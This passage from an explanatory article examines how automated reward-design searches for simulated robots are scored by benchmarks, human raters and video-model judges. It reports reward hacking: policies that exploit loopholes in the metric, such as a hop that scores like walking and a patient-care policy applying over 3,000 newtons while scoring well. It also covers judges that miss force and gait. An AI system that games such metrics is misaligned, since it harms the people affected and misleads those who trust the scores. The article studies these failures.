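Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips of the trained robots on whether the robot did the task and, for most clips, whether it looked natural. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

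HumanoidBench's reference reward for walking multiplies scores for upright posture, forward speed up to 1 metre per second and low effort. It does not measure how the feet move, so the hand-written backward hop could score about as well as the nine learned policies that passed 75 per cent of the full reward but did not look natural. The trained robots flailed, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings across HumanoidBench were the lowest possible.

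The next table shows how well human ratings of task completion matched the benchmark scores. Both averages are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple MuJoCo bodies | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Caring for a patient (Assistax) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
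| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations in the last two rows have different causes. On HumanoidBench, people gave lower scores than the benchmark because its reward counts upright forward movement that people wouldn't call walking. On the patient-care tasks, people gave higher scores because the robot's arm seemed to be in the right place and they couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. One policy that was supposed to scratch an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain, while scoring well on the reference reward.

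Force is almost invisible in video. Bora's humanoid appeared in the log to have lifted its foot while the foot still carried 360 newtons, and a foot that barely rests on the floor looks much like one that bears weight. Speed is also hard to judge. The video judges in BIRD saw 20 frames spread evenly over each attempt, which would be one frame every 0.75 seconds for a 15-second Humanoid episode. At two footsteps a second, the robot would take one or two steps between frames, so the judge would have to guess the gait from poses. To tell 1 metre per second from 0.8, it would also have to notice a 15-centimetre difference in the distance covered between frames.

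BIRD's video judge matched the benchmark score as closely as the human raters did on poor policies, and slightly more closely on middling ones. On high-scoring policies, its average error almost doubled to 0.42 on the same 0-to-1 scale, versus about 0.23 for the human raters. Such a judge is therefore least reliable when a search must choose between a good policy and a very good one.

The researchers recommend giving the judge measurements such as speed along with the video. That may not be enough for gaits. The panel that rated ROOT received facts from the simulator and three camera views, and still gave high marks to some poor trots:

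| Method | Panel's rating of the trot | Score computed from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 87% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 80% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 10% |
| LAPP, preferences only | 3.94 | 0% |

Language to Rewards uses a language model to set the weights of ready-made reward terms. This version of LAPP lacked the hand-written reward it normally builds on. The simulator's score is the product of survival, speed tracking, foot coordination and smoothness, so failure in any one lowers it. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that ratings from video models can't establish correct coordination on their own.

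### More search against an imperfect score

The case for automated search is strong when the score measures the intended behavior well. It tries far more rewards than a person would, and in Eureka's and RDA's tests it found rewards that scored higher than the experts'. It's also quick, although E-SDS's 99 minutes exclude the work of preparing the prompts.

If the score has a loophole, trying more candidate rewards can make the search more likely to select a policy that exploits it. Suppose that 5 per cent of candidate rewards train a hop that scores 0.95 on the metric, and that the best proper walk scores 0.90. A designer who trains one policy gets the hop 5 per cent of the time. A search that trains 40 policies and keeps the highest scorer gets it 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), and one that trains 80 gets it 98 per cent of the time. If the walk scored 0.96 instead, more search would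 help. Whether more search helps therefore depends on which behaviour scores highest, and a designer rarely knows this in advance.

A person in the loop would probably have noticed the hop in the first video. The BIRD paper hypothesizes that stronger search will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective. It doesn't test this directly, because it never measures naturalness while varying the amount of search. The problem looks smaller outside HumanoidBench. Across all the tasks rated for naturalness, only 11 of the 75 clips that people judged to have completed the task well looked unnatural.

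Naturalness is hard to add to the objective. The two raters agreed well on whether a task was done (rank correlation 0.83) but only moderately on whether the motion looked natural (0.54). They agreed almost completely on the humanoids, whose gaits were plainly bad, so a human check may be most reliable for catching gross failures of walking and least reliable for choosing between two decent gaits.

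People also caught faults that the automated loop had missed. Some task descriptions were inaccurate, and some camera views hid the outcome that the video judge was scoring. The researchers corrected the views after a person looked at the clips. The main experiments ran about 1,500 searches, most of which trained 40 policies, so nobody could have watched every policy.
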